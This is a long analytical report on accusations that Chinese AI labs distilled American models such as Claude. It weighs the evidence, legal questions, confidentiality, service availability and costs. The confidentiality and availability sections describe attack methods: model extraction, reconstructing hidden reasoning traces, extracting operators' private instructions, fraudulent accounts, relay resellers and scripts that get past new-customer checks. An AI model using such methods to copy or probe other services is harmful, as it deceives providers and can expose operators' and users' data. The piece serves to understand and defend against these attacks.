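The September 2026 advisory from the three US agencies covers more companies than Anthropic's disclosures. It says DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have together taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory lists the models each company copied, but its entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot do not explain how the agencies know.

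According to the agencies, DeepSeek copied 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. However, DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those 12 models were available.

| Period | Listed models that came out | DeepSeek's own releases |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | V3 (December 2024) |
| January to March 2025 | Claude 3.7 | R1 (January), updated V3 (March) |
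| April to June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4 | Updated R1 (May) |
| July to September 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.1 (August), V3.2-Exp (September) |
| October to December 2025 | None | V3.2 (December) |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" because OpenAI has not released models with exactly those names. The agencies may mean GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

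DeepSeek kept the names V3 and R1 for improved versions, so later updates could explain most of the mismatch, but not the presence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025, too late for a campaign that ended in "mid-2025". The original R1 is the more important case, because it made DeepSeek famous as a low-cost rival. Of the models in the table, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out early enough to have contributed to it, and neither is a reasoning model. The table does not include o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was available in preview from September 2024 and would have been the obvious teacher.

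The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. The figure is not the full cost of the model, since DeepSeek states in its technical report that it covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

Moonshot's list has different problems. It includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 with open weights under a permissive licence. Anyone can download that model and run it privately, so Moonshot didn't need fraudulent accounts to use it, and training on its answers takes nothing that OpenAI had withheld. The list also includes GPT-3, but OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, and the agencies say Moonshot's campaign began in mid-2025.

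The most serious accusation against Moonshot concerns Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. Moonshot said that K3 performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available (Gordon, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). Six days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). The advisory repeated the accusation in September and said that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data.

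These errors and oddities make the lists too unreliable to show which American model contributed to which Chinese one. The companies may still have copied American models, since a list can include wrong models even when copying took place, and Anthropic has separate evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

### What the accused companies and China replied

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published. Alibaba did not immediately comment on the June letter. According to the blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot answered the accusation about Fable by pointing out that K3 was released only 37 days after Fable 5, which it called too short a time to train a leading model.

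Moonshot's argument is good against the claim that it built K3 from Fable's answers, but weaker against the claim that it used some of them, because a developer can add new examples in the last weeks of training. Lambert, who is sceptical about the effects of distillation, also thinks that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3 because of the dates. The argument about dates doesn't apply to the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, because those involved older Claude models.

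The Chinese government has rejected the accusations as a whole. Its embassy in Washington said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property (TechRadar, *Extraction and distillation*). In July the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the US claims lacked evidence and legal backing and amounted to a double standard (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). It cited the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases, and added that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. After the September advisory, the ministry called the claims groundless and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Associated Press, 2026).

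American developers also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how the US laboratory Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling. Thinking Machines had a legal way to do this because Moonshot had released K2.5 openly, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of GPT and Claude. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites the American coding model Composer 2, which its developer built directly on K2.5's published weights rather than through distillation.

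The charge of a double standard therefore depends on whether a developer's permission matters. The training technique is the same in both cases, but Moonshot chose to give its model away and Anthropic did not. The ministry's argument also does not address the fraudulent accounts, which would be deceptive even if distillation were acceptable.

### How much does copying improve a rival's model?

Three years before these disclosures, distillation from commercial models looked like a poor way to catch up. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first found the copies competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data did not cover well. The copies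 had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more by building better base models.

Copiers now collect far more material, and more kinds of it. Lambert estimated in February 2026 that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is at least a thousand times the largest amount in the 2023 experiments. For comparison, the open model Olmo 3, which Lambert helped to build, had a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens. Besides finished replies, the new material includes worked reasoning and records of a model using tools.

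Lambert judged that this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model, but did not consider it a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' success. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. The advisory instead infers from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' work. The scale shows that the companies thought the answers worth collecting, but not how much the answers improved their models.

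Knowing where distilled data enters training helps in judging between these views. A developer first trains a base model on a vast collection of text, then fine-tunes it on good examples of the desired behaviour, and finally uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own graded attempts. Another model's answers are most useful as examples for fine-tuning.

The sceptics argue that most of the recent progress comes from the last stage. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as a "cold start", which gets a model to the point where it succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts. The post says that developers can do without this help, and cites a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without starting examples. That version worked,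 though it was less efficient to train and somewhat erratic. The post also argues that if the Americans cut off access, Chinese developers could pay experts at home to write examples, as Western laboratories already do.

In a mid-2026 article, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert added the practical objection that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Open research projects have struggled to improve their training data by switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller, less obvious model sometimes works better. Answers from an ill-suited teacher can make a student model worse. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

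Anthropic's evidence complicates this argument. The Zyphra researcher names the diversity of practice tasks and the reliability of grading as real bottlenecks in reinforcement learning. Anthropic says copiers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks and, in DeepSeek's case, to score answers. A copier can therefore use another company's model to support reinforcement learning, the last stage, without training on that model's answers at that stage. Lambert replies that very few samples were graded, that models are unreliable graders, and that a model as expensive as Fable would cost too much to use this way. But he accepts that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of fine-tuning, and a copier can get those from Claude too.

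Both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic sells the model that its rivals are copying. The Zyphra researcher says the company prefers to distil from models rather than from people because it is much cheaper, and Lambert builds open models that depend on synthetic data. Settling the question would require training Kimi K3 or Qwen both with and without Claude's answers, which none of them can do.

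Benchmark records do not settle the matter either. SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 50 tests. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 was 5 points ahead of Kimi K3. The gap was narrowest before any of the campaigns for which Anthropic has published dates, and it widened during 2025, when the agencies say copying was well under way. Earlier copying from OpenAI might explain some of the early narrowing. But the lead has not simply shrunk as reported copying has grown, and SCSP warns that the index can't separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering.

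Distillation probably saves a capable laboratory time and money in areas where it has fallen behind. Lambert's example is a difficult physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A rival could buy a first set of worked solutions rather than wait for its own model to produce some, but it would still need a strong base model and a great deal of reinforcement learning. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly estimates that losing access to distillation would be a "temporary setback" for some Chinese laboratories, and that independent ones would suffer more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

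### Lost sales and a shorter lead

A developer whose model is copied still has the model, so its loss comes from having to compete with the copy. DW reported that Kimi K3 matched or beat Claude on some tests at a fraction of the cost. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told the broadcaster that 98% of customers would not find a small difference in quality "worth paying 10 to 20 times more". If Graylin is even roughly right, a developer can lose many of its customers to a model slightly worse than its own.

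The copier's savings can be very large. At $15 per million tokens, the list price of output from Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models in early 2026, Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost between about $2 million and $6 million. The copiers probably paid less, since many of those tokens would be cheaper input, and the US agencies say that Chinese companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. Fudan's article puts the cost of a single training run for a leading American model in the billions or even tens of billions of dollars. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the copier must still train its own model. But the original developer also has to pay for failed experiments, while the copier pays only for the finished model's answers.

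That difference matters most while a model is new. The leading developers charge high prices for abilities that nobody else can offer yet, and they use the revenue to fund the next model. If a rival arrives in three months rather than nine, the developer loses six months of that revenue, even if the rival would have caught up eventually.

It is much harder to say how much of this loss copying has caused. Neither Google's report nor Anthropic's February post gives a figure for lost sales. A customer may leave Claude for Kimi because Kimi is cheap to run or because its weights are open, and both would be true without distillation. Only sales lost because of the quality Kimi gained from Claude's answers count as losses from copying, and nobody has measured those. The April 2026 White House memo on distillation was cautious about the copied models' quality, saying that the campaigns let foreign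 companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, in the words of Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### What contract, copyright and trade secret law protect

Officials and companies often call distillation theft, but the law does not clearly treat it as theft. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's February complaint as alleging a violation of "corporate law", although Anthropic had cited only its own terms and restrictions. Fudan's May 2026 article found no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property. US law is the most relevant because the accusing companies are American.

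Contract law gives the developer its most straightforward claim. A customer who opens an account accepts terms that forbid using the answers to build a competing model, and paying for the answers does not remove that restriction. However, a contract binds only the parties to it. If a copier buys answers from a proxy reseller, the reseller may be the only one that agreed to the terms. Someone who downloads a published collection of Claude's answers may have agreed to nothing. A US judgment is also hard to enforce against a company whose staff and assets are in China.

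Developers have rarely tried to enforce these terms. Interconnects notes that the terms have prohibited competitive distillation for years, and that academics and builders of open models worried about the ban until about 2024. By February 2026, no developer had taken action against the smaller groups among them. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two well-known academic models, were trained on the outputs of GPT models or on conversations with them.

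Copyright gives developers limited protection against the copying of their models' answers. It protects works by human authors, and a US appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a machine cannot be the author. An answer that a model writes by itself therefore usually has no copyright to infringe. OpenAI's standard terms also assign to the customer any rights the company has in an answer. Any copyright that does exist covers the wording and not the underlying idea or method, so it would not stop a student model from learning how to solve an equation.

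A developer that relied on copyright would also face an awkward precedent from its own industry. In June 2025, a California court ruled that Anthropic's training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, a legal exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. A copier could make the same fair use argument, although the argument would be weaker if the copier's model competed directly with the one it learned from.

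Trade secret law is the area of law that best fits the loss developers describe. US federal law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model's weights and hidden reasoning traces can qualify, but a single answer can't easily qualify because the provider has given it to a customer. The law also allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it, and a paying customer who learns from a model's answers could claim to be doing that.

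Fraudulent accounts weaken that defence, because the statute lists misrepresentation among the improper ways of obtaining a secret. The number of answers may matter too. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used a program to collect more than 43 million life insurance quotes from a website that gave them free to anyone. A US appeals court held that taking so many quotes might amount to stealing the secret database behind them, even though each quote was public. Anthropic could argue that 151 million answers reveal something about Claude that no single answer does. But the competitor's program copied part of an existing database, entry by entry, whereas a distilled model approximates Claude's behaviour and contains none of its weights.

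## Does copying a model breach confidentiality, and whose?

The insurance case depended on whether many permitted disclosures can add up to a forbidden one, and the same question arises with AI models. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) write in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* that model stealing attacks "endanger the confidentiality of machine learning models offered as a service", which contradicts Google's statement. The counterargument is that a copier receives only answers, each of which the provider sent to a customer entitled to read it.

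Besides the model, the secrets involved include training data, operators' private instructions and users' conversations. These belong to different people, and copying affects each differently.

### What permitted answers reveal together

A customer's right to read each answer doesn't cover everything the answers reveal together. Suppose a company tells its staff that the average salary in a ten-person team is $50,000. One person leaves, and the company announces that the average for the other nine is $48,000. Anyone who saw both figures can work out that the leaver earned $68,000, because the team's total fell from $500,000 to $432,000. The company chose to share both averages but never agreed to disclose that salary.

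The bank's fraud model has the same weakness. Three scores that the bank was willing to sell were enough to calculate two weights and a constant that it wanted to keep secret. Carlini and colleagues similarly worked out two hidden sizes that OpenAI wanted to keep private. An attacker who did this without OpenAI's permission would have obtained restricted information, which is an unauthorised disclosure by NIST's definition. Recovering a model's parameters therefore breaches its confidentiality.

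The reply is more persuasive for distillation, which reveals no parameters. It then matters whether the provider was keeping the copied information secret. Providers withhold reasoning traces, for example, but sell ordinary answers.

### Reasoning traces that the provider withheld

If a copier tricks a model into printing its hidden reasoning trace, confidentiality has clearly failed. Google says it prevented this in the campaign it described. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) examines whether ordinary prompting can get models with hidden traces to write out reasoning that is useful for training. It cautions that fluent reasoning in a model's visible output isn't necessarily the same as its hidden trace.

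Other copiers reconstruct the hidden reasoning from what the provider shows. Zhang and colleagues, whose reconstructed traces substantially improved a student model, call their method trace inversion. They gave 10,000 problems to an open model that displays its full reasoning, then trained an "inversion model" to reproduce that reasoning from only the problem, the answer and a short summary. Finally, they gave the inversion model the answers and summaries of the model they wanted to copy, and it produced a plausible trace for each.

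The researchers tested the method on DeepSeek's R1, which shows its reasoning, so they could compare the reconstructed traces with the real ones. The inversion model had learned from a much weaker model than R1. Its traces averaged 4,972 tokens, against 6,131 for R1's own, and scored 53 out of 100 for overlap with R1's wording. Without the summaries, the score was 49. An untrained model that was only prompted for a trace scored 35, though it wrote only about 1,000 tokens. Two solutions to the same problem share many words and numbers anyway, so a score of 53 doesn't mean the method recovered half of R1's reasoning.

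The reconstructions were still useful. A small Qwen model scored 31.6% on a test of physics, chemistry and maths after training on traces reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's output, but only 19.7% after training on the weak open model's own traces. Some of that gain may come from GPT-5.4 mini's correct answers, since the weak model probably got many of the problems wrong. In some tests, student models learned more from reconstructed traces than from real ones, which contain dead ends and reversals.

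A trace can therefore be useful for training without accurately recording the hidden reasoning. *RECAST* (2026), which presents another reconstruction method, treats its traces as a proxy for the model's true reasoning. Confidentiality protects particular information, and producing a useful substitute does not disclose it. The line between substitute and disclosure may become harder to maintain. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) aims to reproduce the reasoning patterns of the specific model under attack from its final answers alone. If such methods succeed, they will reveal part of how that model actually reasons, but only its provider will be able to check how much.

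### A million answers that the provider sold

A copier who buys a million ordinary answers from a model first needs a million suitable questions. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied how much of a copy's quality comes from those questions rather than from the original model. They copied a model that sorts small photographs into ten categories and a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. For each copy, they started with some of the inputs from the original's training set and asked the original to label them.

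| Share of the original's training inputs held by the copier | Accuracy of the photo copy | Accuracy of the sentence copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| 50% | 92.1% | 81.9% |
| Original model, for comparison | 95.5% | 83.6% |

The copies were about equally accurate whether they learned from the original's full probabilities, its labels alone, or the correct labels that came with the data. Full probabilities helped somewhat only when the copier had little suitable data. Shafran and colleagues concluded that the original mainly served as a "labeling oracle", a source of labels that the copier could often have bought elsewhere. At Amazon's price of 4 cents per photograph, human labels for all 60,000 would cost $2,400.

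Copiers who lack suitable inputs can generate artificial ones, but they need far more of them. One such attack on the photo model used 20 million queries, so it would be cheaper than paying for the labels only if each query cost less than $0.00012. A copier with 3,000 real photographs could pay up to $0.80 per query before labels became the cheaper option. The researchers also built versions of the models that gave plausible but false answers to unfamiliar inputs. Copiers with little real data then did much worse in most of the tests, because they couldn't tell which answers to trust.

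Shafran and colleagues argue that people often exaggerate the practical threat from extraction, because the copier bears costs similar to the original developer's. Their experiments also support the reply about confidentiality, since the copier brought the data and the provider returned its model's outputs on that data, which are what it sells.

Language models fit this account less well. The researchers make an exception for fields such as medicine, where labels are expensive, and in that respect a worked proof or a long program is closer to a medical diagnosis than to the label "dog". Anthropic also says that copiers had Claude write practice tasks. If so, Claude supplied some of the questions as well as the answers. Someone who copies a language model therefore gets much more from the provider, but the provider would still sell that material to other customers.

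Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so a Chinese laboratory that opens an account under a false identity is not an authorised recipient. By the ISO test, every answer it receives is an unauthorised disclosure. But any approved customer could have obtained the same answer for a few cents, so the answer was hardly a secret, and "breach of confidentiality" poorly describes what the developer lost.

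### An operator's private instructions

A shop's customers are not supposed to read the hidden instructions given to its AI assistant, but the model can repeat them. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers used hostile queries to extract such instructions, and warn that hidden reasoning traces may contain them too.

Most copying doesn't put the shop's instructions to its assistant at risk, because a copier with its own API account writes its own instructions. But a rival could distil the assistant through the shop's website. The assistant's answers would reflect the shop's instructions, so a student model trained on those answers would learn to follow many of the same rules, even if its owner never read them. The rival would need a separate attack to get the exact wording. However, an attempt to force out the assistant's reasoning traces might reveal the wording too, in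 which case the shop would lose a secret because the rival was trying to copy another company's model.

### Training data and two other kinds of attack

Model extraction is easily confused with data extraction, which makes a model reproduce text it memorised during training, such as an email or a page of a novel. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data. *AI Product Security* (2023) discusses membership inference under the same heading as model extraction, because both use the model's answers to uncover something hidden. Its example is an attacker who uses a model trained on medical records to find out whether a certain person's record was among them.

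Copying a model usually reveals neither the text of its training data nor whether a particular record was in it. However, some older kinds of model store training examples among their parameters, and Tramèr and colleagues recovered recognisable handwritten digits when they copied one.

Developers commonly use membership inference to check whether a model protects its training data, and differential privacy to provide that protection. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the finished model very much. The parameter ε sets this limit, with smaller values giving stronger protection. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) proves that neither a good result on membership inference tests nor differential privacy guarantees that a model won't reproduce its training text.

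The reason is that the two approaches measure different things. Let p₀ be the chance that someone could guess a piece of text without the model, and p₁ the chance of obtaining it with the model's help. Differential privacy limits how far p₁ can rise above p₀, while data extraction depends on p₁ alone. Leaving out a small error term, the limit is:

p₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀)

When ε = 1, the formula allows the model to produce the text up to 73% of the time if an outsider would guess it half the time. If the outsider's chance is one in a billion, the formula allows only about three in a billion. Differential privacy can therefore protect an unpredictable account number well and still let a model reproduce a famous passage.

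This makes the result a somewhat weaker warning about confidentiality, because text that outsiders can easily guess is not much of a secret. Its author may still hold the copyright. But nobody can estimate p₀ accurately for ordinary language, so a provider can't tell from ε alone how exposed a given email is.

A model that never reproduces a patient's record may still respond to it in a way that shows the record was in its training data. If that data came from a cancer clinic, the record's presence alone reveals something private about the patient.

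### Measuring how hard a text is to extract

The same researchers propose a direct measure called (l,b)-inextractability. A service has this property if an attacker who can only send queries needs at least 2^b of them, on average, to make it produce any protected sequence of l tokens. If p* is the attacker's best chance of success in a single query, for the most exposed sequence of that length, then:

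b = −log₂ p*

A sequence that the model always reproduces on the first attempt gives b = 0. If the best chance is 1 in 1,024, then b = 10.

To estimate p*, the researchers feed the protected text to the model and check how highly it ranks each correct token among all possible next tokens. A token in fourth place can't have a probability above 1/4, because at least three others are as likely or more so. Multiplying these limits gives a ceiling for the whole sequence:

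p* ≤ 1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/r_l

Here r₁ is the rank of the first token, and so on. For a four-token sequence with ranks 1, 2, 1 and 4, the ceiling is 1/8 and b is 3. An attacker who reached that ceiling would succeed within eight attempts about 66% of the time.

The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes an attacker who chooses the best settings for every token, which in practice would require already knowing the text. It is useful to a provider that wants to know the worst case, but it doesn't predict what real attackers will achieve.

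In tests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the researchers compared this cost with that of guessing the text using a different language model. For many ten-token sequences from web pages, b fell from around 10 to nearly 0. The most exposed texts were repetitive ones, such as form emails, and highly distinctive ones. Text tended to be easier to extract from larger models. Further training cut the share of book passages that an attacker could extract within 2³² queries from 20% to 0.4%.

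The models could also produce text that was not in their training data, so a plausible private email in a model's output doesn't prove that the model memorised one.

### Can a copy pass personal data on?

Personal data could pass from one model to another if the original memorises it and includes it in an answer, the copier keeps that answer for training, and the new model, or student, learns it well enough to repeat it. Liu, Evans and Xiong provide evidence for the last step. They trained a small language model on emails from the energy company Enron, and it could reproduce sequences from them. But they didn't train one model on another's answers, so the experiment doesn't show data passing through every step.

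More queries make a leak more likely, because a copier might obtain any of the original model's memorised texts by accident. If there are M protected sequences, the guaranteed protection against obtaining at least one of them falls from b to b − log₂ M. With a million sequences, a guarantee of b = 30 drops to about 10, or roughly 1,000 queries. Anthropic attributes far more exchanges than that, 151 million, to Alibaba. However, this calculation assumes that every query is an ideal attempt to extract protected text, which a copier's coding problems are not.

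A leak would be difficult to undo. A person could ask the original developer to delete their data, but the developer couldn't remove it from the copier's files or from a student model that others had already downloaded.

An exact copy would pose a greater risk because it would repeat whatever the original repeats. Its owner could also run unlimited membership tests on it without the provider noticing, which is the sort of reconnaissance Jagielski and Papernot had in mind. A copy distilled from text is probably too inexact for most such tests, which depend on small differences in the original's confidence.

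### Other customers' conversations

Copying a model by querying it does not by itself reveal other customers' conversations, however many queries the copier sends. The model's answer depends on its weights, the text supplied with the request and a few settings. Sending a message doesn't change the weights, and the provider keeps each customer's text separate.

This separation can fail in two ways. The provider may train a later model on customers' conversations, which then carry the risks of training data described above. Or the software around the model may have a fault, as in March 2023, when a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. Neither failure requires anyone to copy the model, so Google's claim about confidentiality is sound for people who use a service directly.

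### Resellers and rival chatbots

People who reach a model through a proxy reseller have less confidentiality. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes such a reseller, also called a relay or "transfer station", as a service that passes traffic to American models, often at a steep discount. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. The reseller forwards each customer's prompt to the provider from one of its own accounts and returns the answer. Encryption protects the prompt on its way to the reseller and again on its way to the provider, but the reseller can read and store everything that passes through it.

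The mixed traffic that Anthropic found shows that copiers and ordinary customers use some of the same resellers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the US agencies list transfer stations among the routes that the accused companies used. If a reseller with thousands of programmers as customers saved their conversations, it would have a ready-made training set of realistic questions paired with a leading model's answers.

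There is little evidence that resellers sell these conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls "buying up third-party conversations" an "elusive vector", which suggests that the practice is hard to trace. Low prices do not prove it either, since a reseller could also undercut the provider by using stolen payment cards or free trial credit. Resellers can certainly read their customers' prompts, and there is good evidence that copiers use resellers, but the sale of conversations remains a plausible allegation.

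The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot forwarded its own customers' messages to Claude, presented the replies as the work of its own model, Kimi, and relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) adds Anthropic's claim that the forwarded prompts exposed sensitive military and government data.

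Moonshot's customers, not Anthropic's, lost confidentiality in this case. They typed messages into a Chinese company's product, and the messages ended up with an American company they had not chosen to deal with.

Anthropic is the only source for these details, but its account of them is more reliable than its account of how much its rivals' models improved, because the messages arrived on its own systems and it could read them.

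## Does copying a model make the service less available?

Anyone collecting training data from a service needs it to stay available, because an outage interrupts the collection. Likewise, Moonshot could pass off Claude's replies as Kimi's only while Claude kept answering. A denial-of-service attacker, by contrast, tries to make the service unavailable by sending so many requests that legitimate users can't get through.

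Copiers' methods reflect this dependence. Anthropic suspected that DeepSeek's synchronised accounts were sharing the work to get answers faster and more reliably, and to avoid detection. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies' systems switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. The companies also divide their requests among several providers and cloud platforms, which makes the campaigns harder to spot and incidentally spreads the load.

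Someone copying a model can unintentionally slow the service down, which makes it less available. The effect on other users depends on how much of the provider's capacity the copying uses. OWASP, a foundation that catalogues software weaknesses, lists model copying and denial of service under the same heading, according to SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models*.

### The load on a large provider

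Anthropic did not say how long the three campaigns it disclosed in February lasted. If we assume 90 days, their 16 million exchanges come to about two a second:

16,000,000 / (90 × 24 × 60 × 60) ≈ 2.1

The table repeats this calculation for Alibaba. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* gives exact dates for the first Alibaba count. For the second, we assume the campaign ran throughout May, June and July. The last column uses Nathan Lambert's estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, made for Moonshot and MiniMax.

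| Campaign | Exchanges | Days | Exchanges per second | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | 16 million | 90 (assumed) | 2.1 | 1–3 million |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 45 | 7.4 | 4–11 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 92 (assumed) | 19 | 11–28 million |
| Alibaba's busiest day | 3 million | 1 | 35 | 21–52 million |

OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion prompts a day, or 29,000 a second. Alibaba's larger campaign averaged one request for every 1,500 ChatGPT prompts.

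Request counts understate the load because a chat prompt may be a single line, while an exchange with a coding agent can include whole files and pages of reasoning. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its API, which does not include ChatGPT, processed 6 billion tokens a minute. Alibaba's campaign averaged between 0.2% and 0.5% of that volume and stayed below 1% on its busiest day.

These percentages are rough because they compare Alibaba's queries to Anthropic's models with OpenAI's traffic. If Claude's total traffic were a tenth of OpenAI's API traffic, Alibaba's queries on its busiest day would have made up between 3.5% and 9% of Claude's traffic. That could noticeably lengthen delays if Anthropic was already short of capacity. Anthropic has announced higher usage limits for Claude alongside a deal for more computing power from SpaceX, which suggests that limited capacity had been restricting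 how much ordinary customers could use Claude.

Copiers may also concentrate their requests on a model in high demand, as MiniMax did when it switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model. But MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, spread over 90 days, average fewer than two a second. The switch would therefore have added less than one request a second to the new model's load, and a legitimate company with a busy coding tool could easily send more.

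### A small firm with one model

The same campaign could matter much more to a small firm. Suppose a firm has fine-tuned a model to answer tax questions and runs it on a few GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. Together the GPUs can generate 5,000 tokens a second, and the firm's customers use 3,000 of those at busy times. These numbers are only illustrative, since real speeds vary widely with the model and hardware. A copier then starts sending two questions a second, as in the February campaigns.

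If each answer is 500 tokens long, the copier uses 1,000 tokens a second, and the GPUs go from 60% busy to 80% busy. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time to complete a request is:

T = S / (1 − u)

Here S is the time the request would take on an idle machine and u is the share of capacity in use. A request takes 2.5S at 60% use and 5S at 80%, so customers wait twice as long even though the firm still has spare capacity. GPUs process many requests together, so real delays would grow more slowly at first but still rise steeply as the machines approached full use.

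If the copier asks for detailed reasoning and each answer runs to 2,000 tokens, the copier alone uses 4,000 tokens a second. Total demand is then 7,000 tokens a second, and the GPUs can't keep up. After an hour, the backlog is 7.2 million tokens, or 24 minutes of work for all the GPUs. A customer who then asked a question would think the service was down, although the copier is sending no more questions than before.

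A copier would rarely need 16 million answers from such a firm. The bank's rival wanted only 50,000 fraud scores, or about one every two and a half minutes over 90 days. But a rival that requested 50,000 answers in an hour, or about 14 a second, could overload the tax firm's GPUs even if the answers were short. One attack on Shafran and colleagues' photo model used 20 million queries, but each would need far less computing than generating a page of text.

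Even a careless copier has reasons to send its queries more slowly. A backlog delays the copier's own answers, and a sudden slowdown in the service may lead the firm to check who is sending the traffic. Copying can make a small firm's service less available, but the copier can usually avoid this and still get the same data by taking a few days longer.

### Who pays for the queries

The tax firm could prevent the delays by automatically renting more GPUs when demand rises. Its customers would then get their answers on time, but the firm would have to pay for the extra machines, which is a financial loss rather than a loss of availability.

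A copier with an ordinary API account pays for every token, so the provider earns revenue from the queries, but it earns nothing if the copier uses free trials or stolen payment cards. Google Threat Intelligence Group caught one group linked to China trying to use a public script that registers premium accounts, gets past the checks on new customers and immediately cancels the accounts. As far as Google reported, the group was using AI for hacking, but a copier could use the same script.

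Copying a model can make the service unavailable by using up the operator's budget. Suppose a shop offers an AI assistant on its public website, and each answer costs the shop one cent. A rival could collect a million answers to distil the assistant, which would cost the rival nothing and the shop $10,000. If the shop has set a spending limit of $5,000 a month, the assistant stops after 500,000 answers, for customers as well as the rival.

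A spending limit can therefore prevent a large bill but cause an outage. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that many providers set no limit on the tokens an account can use, to avoid interrupting their customers' work. Without a limit, the service stays available to the shop's customers, but the shop could face a much larger bill.

Flat-rate subscriptions cause a different kind of loss, because providers price them on the assumption that most subscribers will use only part of their allowance. Suppose a $200 monthly plan costs the provider $100 in computing for a typical subscriber and $500 for one who uses the full allowance. A team of developers sharing the plan could easily use all of it, and the provider would lose $300 a month, or $300,000 on a thousand such plans. The three US agencies advise AI companies to monitor the ratio of subscriptions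 to usage and to look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can.

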